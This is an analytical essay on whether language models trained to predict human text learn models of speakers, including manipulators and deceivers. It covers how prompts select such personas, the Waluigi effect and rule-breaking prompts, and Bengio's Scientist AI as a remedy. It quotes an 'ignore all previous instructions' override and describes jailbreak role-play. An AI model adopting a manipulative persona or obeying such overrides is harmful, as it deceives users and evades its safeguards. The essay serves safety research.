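# Predictive models of human speakers as a source of manipulation and simulated agency

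## Continuing a text and answering a question

A large language model is a program that computes the probability that one piece of text follows another. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts well how passages continue in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. People write to inform each other, but also to sell, flatter, frighten and cheat, and a program that predicts their writing well may need some internal representation of those purposes. This worries some researchers because a program that can predict a swindler's next sentence can also produce it, and the reader may believe it. One proposed remedy is a system that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true, rather than continuing the text.

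### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction means training a model to give the probability of each possible next token. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes such a model as a conditional distribution:

$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the next token, $x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}$ are all the tokens before it, and the vertical bar means "given". To write something, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. None of these steps checks whether the text is true. In training, the model scores better the more probability it puts on the token that the author actually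 wrote, regardless of whether that author was careful, confused or lying.

Conditioning a model means fixing part of its input, usually by typing a prompt, so that it predicts what would follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's training data to the output of a camera: the camera records some of the world, and the model predicts recordings. A prompt can therefore fix only what the camera would show. In the paper's example of a diamond in a vault, a user can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, a prompt can include a page on which a doctor calls a medicine safe, but that does not condition the model on the medicine being safe.

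A speaker model is whatever inside a predictor represents an author's knowledge, goals, honesty and intended audience. It need not be a separate part. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and that these representations influence how the models continue the text. He attributes the beliefs to the predicted author. He sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about, say, the medicine, when its training texts come from people who disagree.

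A simulated agent is a goal-directed character whose words or choices a predictor produces by predicting them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which a base model, one trained only on next-token prediction, finishes a story. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he writes her a lukewarm reference, which reduces her chances. David is a simulated agent because he has a goal and lets Linda down to pursue it. Both characters are fictional, so the story harmed nobody.

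Developers make commercial chatbots by training base models further to give helpful answers. Marks and colleagues interpret this training as refining one character, the Assistant, whose words the network still predicts. They are unsure how complete this account is.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper treats deception, which it defines as deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

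A company selling a medicine persuades with reasons if its leaflet sets out the trial results, including the bad ones. It deceives if the leaflet leaves out the patients who died. It manipulates readers without stating a falsehood if the leaflet is accurate but warns that stocks are running low and that good parents do not wait.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both. One popular test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses the target's rationality. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that this test misses some manipulation and also counts some influence that isn't manipulative. Charm and peer pressure can manipulate people who are reasoning properly. People also accept most testimony without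 consciously reasoning about it, yet hardly anyone would call ordinary testimony manipulative.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition of manipulation and sorted the existing ones by four ingredients: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is the hardest of these to apply when the speaker is a prediction. They count a system as intending something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. When a network predicts a con artist's next line, the character plans to deceive, but it is far from clear whether the network plans anything. A definition that includes the word "deliberately", such as the one from Akbulut and colleagues, might therefore not count the line as manipulation.

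The 2024 paper avoids this problem by defining manipulative *outputs*. These are outputs that are likely to change a user's beliefs, preferences or behavior, do so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and are likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The definition doesn't require any intention in the network. This seems the right choice here, because someone who stops taking a necessary medicine because of a con artist's line is harmed whether or not anyone meant it.

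### The probability that a statement is true

Posterior answering starts from a different quantity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would build theories to explain its data and answer questions from them, without pursuing goals of its own. Before any data come in, each theory has a prior probability, and simpler theories have more of it. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the theory's description. If $L$ is in bits, every extra bit halves the prior. The data then shift the weights by Bayes' rule:

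$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. A theory ends up with a large share of it by being simple and by having made the actual data probable. To find out whether a statement $y$ is true in a situation $x$, the system averages over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theory}} P(y \mid \text{theory}, x) \times P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data})$$

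Statisticians call this the posterior predictive. In words: work out how probable the statement would be if a given theory were correct, multiply by that theory's posterior probability, do this for every theory, and add up the results. (This version assumes that $x$ is only a setting. If $x$ is itself evidence about which theory is right, the weights have to be $P(\text{theory} \mid x, \text{data})$.)

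Take the question "Is this medicine safe?" It needs rewording before the formula applies, since "safe" is too vague to be simply true or false. One definite statement in its place is "None of the next 1,000 patients who take this medicine will suffer serious liver damage." Imagine just two theories with equal priors. On the first, the medicine damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, and on the second, one in 1,000. The data are a trial in which 1,000 patients took the medicine and none came to harm. A clean trial like that has a probability of about 0.90 under the first theory and 0.37 under the second, so the posteriors come out at about 0.71 and 0.29. The next 1,000 patients are in the same position as the first 1,000, which gives

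$$0.90 \times 0.71 + 0.37 \times 0.29 \approx 0.75$$

The figures are invented, but they show how averaging reduces overconfidence. A learner that kept only the better-fitting theory would have answered 0.90. Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a safety hazard in itself, because ordinary training methods do not lead a network to keep a second theory when one already fits.

No computer can compute the sum over every theory that someone might write down. The 2025 proposal would train a neural network to approximate the sum, but it acknowledges that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

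### One question, two quantities

A next-token predictor's prediction of what follows a question depends on the text before it. If "Is this medicine safe?" appears on the manufacturer's promotional page, a good predictor gives "Yes" a very high probability, because promotional pages usually continue that way. If the same question appears at the bottom of a forum thread where patients describe their liver damage, the probability of "No" rises. The medicine and what is known about it are the same in both cases. Both predictions may also be perfectly calibrated. If 97 out of 100 such promotional pages continue with "Yes", then 0.97 is the correct probability that "Yes" comes next.

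The 0.75 from the worked example is about the medicine's effect on the liver, so it should change when evidence about the medicine changes. A promotional page is some evidence, but it mainly shows that a company made a claim, and companies make similar claims about good and bad medicines. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses a weather example to draw the same contrast. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the planned system would return a probability of rain, such as 0.05, whereas a language model's native probabilities are about which words follow the sentence.

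A language model that is told to make only true statements can still make false ones. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that people who receive such an instruction still lie and make mistakes. A model that predicts human text accurately must therefore assign some probability to both.

Bayesian averaging by itself also does not turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions. Let $y$ be the statement "the next word on this page is *Yes*". The posterior predictive weighs all the theories and is an excellent, well-calibrated next-token predictor, but on the promotional page its answer still reflects what the marketing department would say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that careful probabilistic inference does not prevent deception if the system predicts only things that appear directly in the data. They want the probability that a claim is true, as opposed to the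 probability that someone would make it. For most claims, the truth is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that one can only infer from what it helps explain. The two systems therefore differ in what $y$ refers to, and the proposal works only if training can make $y$ refer to the medicine and keep it from referring to what people say about the medicine.

### The disputed argument

The worry and the remedy developed somewhat separately. Andreas set out the idea of text predictors as models of agents in 2022, and Marks and colleagues credit the pseudonymous writer janus with a similar idea in the same year. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could use a powerful predictor safely. They warned that it might end up predicting a malign AI, but judged careful conditioning to be the safest known way to get advanced work out of such models. Bengio and colleagues were less hopeful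 in 2025, arguing that imitating humans means imitating agents with goals, and proposed Scientist AI as an alternative. The formal case came later from LawZero, the non-profit research organization that Yoshua Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, and proves, under stated assumptions, a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

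Stated as a chain, the argument for the danger runs:

1. Predicting human text well requires speaker models.
2. Some speakers manipulate, so a good predictor of human text has models of manipulators.
3. A prompt can select such a speaker, and the model then continues the text as the manipulator would.
4. A real person reads the continuation, and it works on them as manipulation.

In the medicine example, the model has learned from many sales pages, some of them dishonest. When a patient's question appears in a text that looks like the start of a sales page, the model continues it with a salesman's reply, and the patient believes it.

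People can dispute this chain at different links. Against the first, Hubinger and colleagues list several rival accounts of what goes on inside a language model. One is a loose collection of heuristics, and a model like that might have no real models of speakers. It could still repeat a manipulative phrase from its training data, but it is harder to see how it would adapt the manipulation to a new victim. The second link is hard to deny, at least in its first half. The third depends on how firmly a prompt, or later training, settles who is speaking. The fourth does not follow from the first three, because the story of Linda and David satisfies all three without anyone being deceived.

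Posterior answering leaves the first two links in place. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that an honest Predictor would model other agents' planning and deception, because it must do so to forecast their actions. The designers claim that the proposal breaks the third link. A query may describe a manipulator or quote one at length, and the Predictor may represent him in detail, but it outputs the probability of a statement, never his next sentence. To achieve this, the designers would rewrite the training data so that a person's claim appears only as a record that the person made it. LawZero also expects the trick of writing "ignore all previous instructions" to lose its effect, because the system would treat those words as something that somebody wrote.

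If the third link does break, the fourth has no manipulator's words to deliver. The patient who wanted to know about the medicine gets the number 0.75 and no persuasive text. People act on numbers too, so a wrong or well-timed 0.75 could still influence the patient's decision.

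## Why predicting human text rewards a model of the speaker

The argument for the danger begins with the claim that predicting human text well requires modeling the speaker. This claim rests on how training scores predictions. If a model gives probability $p$ to the text that comes next, its log loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is one bit when $p = 1/2$, two bits when $p = 1/4$, and zero when $p = 1$.

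When an article about a medicine reaches the words "In the trial", the next words depend on what happened in the trial, what the author believes happened, whether the author wants to sell the medicine, and whether the readers are doctors or worried parents. A predictor that can infer any of these from the earlier text will waste less probability on sentences that this author would never write.

### The bits that a seller's motive saves

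Imagine a forum about a medicine. Patients write 90% of the posts, and people who sell the medicine write the other 10% while posing as patients. A post has just described a recovery. At this point a seller writes "Order soon, because stocks are running low" 20% of the time, and a patient writes it 0.1% of the time. A predictor that doesn't distinguish between authors gives the sentence a probability of

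$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0209$$

and loses 5.58 bits when the sentence appears. A predictor that knows the author wants a sale gives it 0.2 and loses 2.32 bits, so knowing the motive is worth 3.26 bits here. It costs something too: when the seller writes anything else, the informed predictor loses 0.32 bits and the uninformed one only 0.03. Over all posts, by sellers and patients alike, knowing which kind of author is writing saves an average of about 0.064 bits at this one point in the text.

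Nobody labels the sellers, so the predictor has to infer them. Suppose that 30% of sellers' posts open with "My doctor was amazed" and only 1% of patients' posts do. After that opening, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a seller from 0.10 to 0.77. The sentence about stocks now gets a probability of 0.154 and costs 2.70 bits, so a single opening line has recovered 2.88 of the 3.26 bits. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the opening affects the later sentence only by revealing the author.)

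Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the general case as a mixture over speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The data never record $z$. Learning it in addition to $c$ would save, on average,

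$$I(u; z \mid c) = H(u \mid c) - H(u \mid c, z)$$

where each $H$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor with that information. This quantity is the mutual information between the speaker's state and the next utterance, and in the forum example it was the 0.064 bits. No predictor that reads only $c$ can collect this saving in full. It can use $c$ to narrow down $z$, as the opening line did. The effort pays off repeatedly because people are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring it can make the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict.

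Experiments with source labels provide similar evidence. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned faster when each document's web address was placed before its text during training. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that, in artificial languages, training with labels improved performance when a later prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden source, but harmed it when the prompt was too short. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the author's goals, since a web address also indicates topic and format.

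### Inferring an intention from words

Andreas describes text as the product of an author who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something that serves those desires, and writes words to carry out that intention. A corpus contains only the words, but inferring the author's beliefs, desires and intentions can help a model predict what comes next. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so to continue the text plausibly, the model must guess what else such a person believes.

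Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the network's internal state, identified the author's type with 98% accuracy after five tokens. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned which claims go together in one author's writing, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

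Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether a reviewer was praising or complaining, and it predicted simplified ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, gives the inference from words to intentions a precise form. It describes human listeners. A speaker wants to pick out an object $o$ and prefers words that leave little doubt about it, so the probability of choosing a true description $w$ falls with the number of objects that $w$ fits. The listener then runs this backwards by Bayes' rule:

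$$P(o \mid w) \propto P(w \mid o) \times P(o)$$

Three pills are on a table: one white and round, one white and oval, and one yellow and round. Someone asks for "the white one". If they want the round white pill, "white" and "round" each fit two pills, so they would say "white" half the time. If they want the oval one, "oval" fits only that pill and is twice as good a choice, so they would say "white" a third of the time. If both white pills were equally likely beforehand, the listener should now give the round one a probability of 0.6. "White" fits both pills equally well, so the listener should favor the round one only because a speaker who wanted the oval one would probably have said "oval".

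The accuracy of this inference depends on how well the listener understands what the speaker wants. In the earlier example, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. Suppose that honest referees write lukewarm letters for 10% of strong candidates and 80% of weak ones. An employer who thinks Linda equally likely to be strong or weak, and believes David is an honest referee, should lower the probability that she is strong from 0.5 to 0.11, but an employer who knows that David would write a lukewarm letter in either case should leave it at 0.5. A predictor of David's letter also needs to know his motive. If it knows that Linda is strong and assumes that David is honest, it will expect warm praise, and its loss in bits on the actual letter will be higher than if it had known his motive.

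### Representing a goal, working out what it requires, and planning

The weakest claim about speaker models is that a network *represents* a goal, meaning that some part of its internal state varies with what the author wants, and changing that part changes the output. A stronger claim is that the network can *compute what a goal implies* in a new situation. If a patient mentions a fear of needles, such a network would have the simulated seller point out that the medicine comes as a tablet. A still stronger claim is that the network *plans*, meaning that it compares possible courses of action by their expected results before choosing one. For example, the simulated seller might send three sympathetic messages to build trust so that the patient will accept the price more easily later.

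Andreas claims that language models sometimes do the first two, but he is doubtful about planning. Planning algorithms typically branch into many possible futures and can run for as long as necessary, whereas a network computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation, but in 2022, when models could read only a few thousand tokens, those steps left less room for the description of the speaker.

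A predictor can also produce the results of planning without planning. Salespeople have worked out how to open, when to mention the price and how to answer doubts, and their sales letters show what they learned. A network that has learned these patterns can follow a sound plan without ever comparing it with alternatives. Readers may find its text as hard to resist as a real planner's, but the network should do worse than the planner in situations that salespeople have never faced.

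### Chess ratings, characters' beliefs and truthful personas

Chess is a convenient place to look for speaker models because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games. The network never saw the rules or the players' ratings. Karvonen fitted a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so a fair amount of the information is easy to extract from the moves. Training improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

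Karvonen also changed the network's estimate of the players' skill directly. He subtracted the network's average internal state in 2,000 games between weak players from its average state in 2,000 games between strong ones, then added the difference to its internal state while it played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. From the normal starting position, this raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, however, adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that this may be because random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network predicted more bad moves even though it was able to play better.

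Later chess models make the simulated player easier to control. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, so experimenters can change the rating while keeping the position and the network fixed. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that in Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, computation moves to deeper layers as the simulated player gets stronger, and compares this with evidence that human experts plan further ahead. This does not show that the network plans, because stronger moves may take more layers to compute for other reasons, and the same paper mentions a network that reached grandmaster level without any search. The chess results are good evidence that networks represent a player's ability, and some evidence that they compute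 what a trait implies, since they choose moves to match a rating in positions they have never seen. Because a rating measures only ability, the results don't show whether networks also represent what a player wants.

Research on characters' beliefs is more relevant to deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of what the victim doesn't know. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested Mistral-7B on stories in which a character lacks some information that the reader has. Many of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, accurately reflected what an all-knowing reader would believe. Most heads did no better than a baseline at reflecting the character's own belief, although some worked well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that shifting the models' internal state along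 directions found by probes (classifiers trained to detect these beliefs) changed the models' answers, including on tasks that the probes had not trained on. It also reports that irrelevant details of the prompt changed the representation of the character's belief but not the reader's.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a network produces such an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied the network's internal state at the end of one prompt into the same place in another. Copying it in late layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed the answer from coffee to tea, the right answer for the other story. Copying it in certain middle layers changed the answer to beer, the other drink in the story the network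 was reading. This makes sense if the middle layers hold a pointer, something like "the first drink mentioned", which later layers use to look up the drink. The tests used only questions that the network had answered correctly, and all three networks in the paper were assistants rather than base models.

That leaves open whether predicting text is enough to produce belief tracking. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, many of them base models, on 192 short passages. For example, a character puts a book in a box, someone moves it to a basket, and the character either sees this happen or doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket" as where the character would look. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character had seen. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, including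 the base model, did best, with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested models on the same task at saved points in their training. The ability appeared late, and only in models that were both large enough and trained on enough text. *Mechanist* (2026) likewise found that the internal mechanism for tracking beliefs develops gradually during training, and concluded that models acquire it from predicting text. The models in these studies are small by current standards. According to the survey, frontier models now match people on many such tests, though small changes to the wording still cause errors.

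A model of the speaker also includes the speaker's honesty. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks group authors who are usually right into a "truthful persona", recognizable by shared features such as a formal style. They asked Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe that read the network's state after the question but before the answer could partly predict whether the answer would be true, scoring about 65% on a standard accuracy measure. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions. On unrelated questions, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such improvement. The researchers acknowledge that "no"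 is often the right answer in this set, and a model could have learned that instead of honesty.

Their cleaner test used arithmetic. They invented speakers who state equations, and gave each operator a true and a false meaning. When some speakers were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong, a small network trained on the equations predicted that a generally truthful speaker would be right even about an operator on which it had never seen that speaker. It did not generalize this way when each speaker was right about a different mixture of operators. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's state, whichever speaker was talking, so the network had apparently computed both and then selected the one that fitted the speaker. A label named each speaker, which makes the task much easier than working out who wrote a web page.

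Kang and colleagues tested base models on something closer to a goal than skill, belief or honesty, using conversations in which a traveler with a private list of wishes talks to an assistant. Asked how they were doing, the human traveler and the base model both said they were well and thanked the assistant. The instruction-tuned version immediately asked for places with outdoor seating, one of the items on its list. Across model families, an automated annotator counted 0.9 to 1.2 wishes per message from base models, 0.9 from people and 2.8 to 6.6 from instruction-tuned models. Kang and colleagues attribute this gap to wording rather than frequency, because base models tend to paraphrase their wishes, while instruction-tuned models reuse the wording of the list, which inflates their count. These results are weak evidence that base models represent the traveler's goals, since a polite reply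 to a greeting doesn't require a model of a goal. Kang and colleagues also warn that base models can lose track of a speaker's state in long conversations.

### Whether surface statistics are enough

A predictor could do well on the forum without representing a wish to sell, just by learning that "My doctor was amazed" makes the sentence about stocks more likely. That solution is simpler for one pair of sentences. But 1,000 suspicious openings and 1,000 typical follow-ups make a million pairs to learn, whereas a network that links each sentence to a single internal "seller" variable needs 2,000 links. The variable also covers pairs that never occurred together in training. Limited capacity and new combinations therefore favor a speaker model, in addition to the bits it saves.

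Networks can learn belief states from next-token prediction, but nobody has proved that they must. A belief state is a summary of the text so far that is as useful as the text itself for predicting everything that follows. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some kinds of data there is a next-token predictor whose final internal state is not a belief state. Its final layer can hold what is needed to predict the next token while omitting information needed for later ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial data from processes with hidden states. Using probes, they found the correct probabilities over those hidden states inside the networks, along with information about the future well beyond the next token.

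Probes on real text are also hard to interpret because authors leave shallow traces. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) found that word length, capitalization and punctuation are already easy to read off from a pretrained network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes on six base models could separate German texts by people from texts by AI systems, but so could classifiers that only counted short sequences of words. When the models were asked who wrote the texts, their answers did not separate the two kinds, so a probe may find a property that the model does not use when it answers.

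The belief tests also contain shallow cues. In the study by Rivière and colleagues, the larger base models did better than chance on false beliefs when the passage ended "Dave thinks the book is in the", but worse than chance when it ended "Dave looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" also led them to predict a false belief even when Dave had watched the book being moved. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, at about the same size as in the models, so it may well come from patterns in language. The models' probabilities could not explain how much people's answers depended on what the character had seen.

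The interventions are harder to explain with a list of surface associations, which gives no obvious reason why adding one direction to a network's state should make it win more chess games, or why copying a state should produce "beer" when that answer fits neither story. Some networks use compact internal variables for some properties of speakers and characters. The base models in the belief tests seem better described as using a partial variable mixed with verbal shortcuts.

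### Modeling the world as well as its authors

A predictor of human text has to model everything that people write about, so one could object that speakers deserve no special place in this argument. To continue a page on liver damage, for example, it needs to know about livers. Karvonen's network likewise had to model the board. A probe recovered the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, and without the board an estimate of the player's rating would be useless for choosing a legal move. Some text also has little to do with anyone's intentions, and Andreas notes that training data include the output of automated processes.

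But the world affects a text mostly through what its author knows and wants to say. If a company hides the deaths in its trial, a model with information about the deaths but not the company will predict that the leaflet mentions them. The arithmetic network held both the true answer and the speaker's false one, and predicting a dishonest leaflet similarly requires information about both the facts and the speaker. The two can be hard to keep separate, and Kang and colleagues report that models do poorly when they must "unknow" facts that the person they are simulating would not know. A simulated seller may therefore draw on more knowledge of medicine, and of customers' fears, than the sellers whose writing the model learned from had.

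### How much persuasion and deception a predictor must represent

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call influencing other people's beliefs one of the primary functions of language. If so, persuasion is common in any large collection of text, but that doesn't settle how much a predictor gains by representing it. The gain depends on the share $s$ of the text that manipulators write and on how far their words differ from everyone else's:

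$$\text{average saving} \leq s \times D(\text{manipulators' words} \parallel \text{other people's words})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits per passage that a predictor needs to encode manipulators' text if it expects them to write like everyone else. On the forum, $D$ is about 1.27 bits. If sellers wrote one post in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the average saving at that sentence would fall from 0.064 bits to about 0.00125. Whether a network uses capacity for such a small gain depends on what else it could learn with that capacity and on how many other sentences the same seller variable would help predict.

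Deception complicates the second factor. A good liar tries to write exactly what an honest person would write. Where he succeeds, $D$ is zero, and representing the lie does not help a predictor with that text. Crude scams differ more from honest writing, so modeling the scammer helps more. Modeling a skilled liar helps predict other text, such as his later messages, when the story has to change, and novels, court reports and confessions that describe what he wanted and what his victim believed. A predictor may learn more about careful liars from text about them than from their lies.

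Base models do seem to represent bad characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites research that found features for a malicious persona in a base model, and those features helped cause broad misbehavior in the assistant made from it. A model's representation of bad motives can still be weak. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared assistant models' ratings of a whistleblower's motives with probes of their internal states. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and the internal signal for both was just as weak, so the low ratings did not mask a harsher internal judgment. Strengthening that signal raised both ratings to the human level. These were aligned models, whose later training may have weakened what they learned from human text.

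## How a prompt selects a speaker

A network that has learned many kinds of author still needs to work out which of them is writing the text in front of it, and the prompt is its only evidence. If the network used that evidence perfectly, its prediction would be the mixture over speakers that Kang and colleagues describe, with a sum over kinds of speaker $s$ in place of the integral:

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{token} \mid s, \text{prompt})$$

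The first factor is the speaker's weight, and the second is the probability that this speaker would write the token next. By Bayes' rule, a speaker's weight is proportional to how common he is multiplied by how likely he was to write the prompt.

Suppose that honest people write 90% of the posts on a forum and manipulators write 10%. The words "trust me" appear in 2% of the honest posts and 10% of the manipulative ones. Out of 1,000 posts, 18 honest ones and 10 manipulative ones contain the phrase, so a prompt with "trust me" in it raises the probability that the writer is a manipulator from 10% to 10/28, or about 36%. If manipulators go on to ask for money 30% of the time and honest people 1% of the time, the probability of such a request rises from 3.9% to 11.4%. A program that writes by drawing from these probabilities will continue as a manipulator would about one time in three, even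 though the user never asked for a manipulator.

Describing the speaker as honest is also only evidence about who is speaking, and it can backfire. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) argues that introducing a character as a smart and honest assistant usually improves the answers, because characters introduced that way on the internet tend to be right. Giving the character an IQ of 9000 should make the answers worse, because such descriptions mostly come from bad fiction, where geniuses make silly mistakes. Adding a sentence that says the story is true doesn't help, since a bad novelist could have written that too. Hubinger and colleagues consider more careful prompts, which imitate high-quality writing or writing from the future.

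### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's post is best known for the more worrying claim that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the opposite one. This is the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo gave several reasons for it. People mostly state rules where someone breaks them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that users discuss them. Stories tend to pair a hero with an antagonist who is the hero's opposite. And describing a character takes many bits of information, but reversing the description takes only a few more, because the traits stay the same and only their signs change.

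The argument about bits is weaker than it looks. A later critique, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, points out that training for a good property should not make its opposite easier to bring out if the property is simple and the training data already contain both. Honesty and dishonesty are both common in human writing, so a short prompt could select a liar even before anyone trained the model to be honest.

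Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot will collapse into a bad character if the conversation runs for long enough. On this view, a chatbot starts as a mixture of an honest speaker and a deceiver who imitates him. Honest talk never rules out the deceiver, who can write every sentence the honest speaker would, but a single revealing remark permanently rules out the honest speaker. Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example, since it turned rude in several published conversations and did not become polite again.

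### Why honest talk still counts as evidence

The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Let $w_s$ be the current weight of speaker $s$, and let $p_s(x)$ be the probability that he writes $x$ next. An exact mixture writes $x$ with probability $p(x) = \sum_r w_r\, p_r(x)$. After it has written $x$, Bayes' rule changes the weight of $s$ to $w_s\, p_s(x)/p(x)$. Averaged over everything the mixture might write, the new weight is

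$$\mathbb{E}[w_s'] = \sum_x p(x) \times \frac{w_s\, p_s(x)}{p(x)} = w_s \sum_x p_s(x) = w_s$$

The last step holds because each speaker's probabilities add up to 1. The same is true for every later token, so each speaker's expected weight stays constant however long the text gets. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale.

When a model writes a post on the forum from scratch, it includes "trust me" 2.8% of the time, which raises the manipulator's weight from 10% to 36%. The other 97.2% of the time, the weight falls to 9.3%. Leaving out the phrase is only weak evidence of honesty, but it happens so often that the average weight stays at exactly 10%.

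A commenter on Nardo's post gave a starker example. The honest speaker always writes the letter A, the deceiver writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weights. The first B permanently rules out the honest speaker. But each A doubles the odds in favor of the honest speaker, so after ten As and no B, the odds are 1,024 to 1. In an endless text, the probability that a B appears is 50%, which is the deceiver's initial weight. Nardo conceded in the comments that the collapse isn't inevitable.

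This result covers only words that the model draws from its own mixture. A user's words come from outside it, so a user who types "trust me" can raise the manipulator's share to 36% every time. Nardo's method for getting chatbots to break their rules relies on this. The user plays a rebel who has come to set the character free, and well-behaved characters rarely appear in such scenes. Nardo also suggested that a model might contain many deceivers, each triggered by a different phrase. The constant average gives no protection if a user happens to type one of those phrases.

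The word "speaker" also has to cover a character's whole story. Several commenters noted that fiction more often reveals a good character to be a villain than the reverse. For example, a character might be honest for nineteen chapters and swindle everyone in the twentieth. The weight of that plot stays constant on average, but the probability that the character is *currently* a swindler rises as chapter twenty approaches. This is probably the best remaining version of Nardo's argument, although it depends on how common such plots are in the texts that a prompt resembles.

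### Forgetting, selecting and retraining

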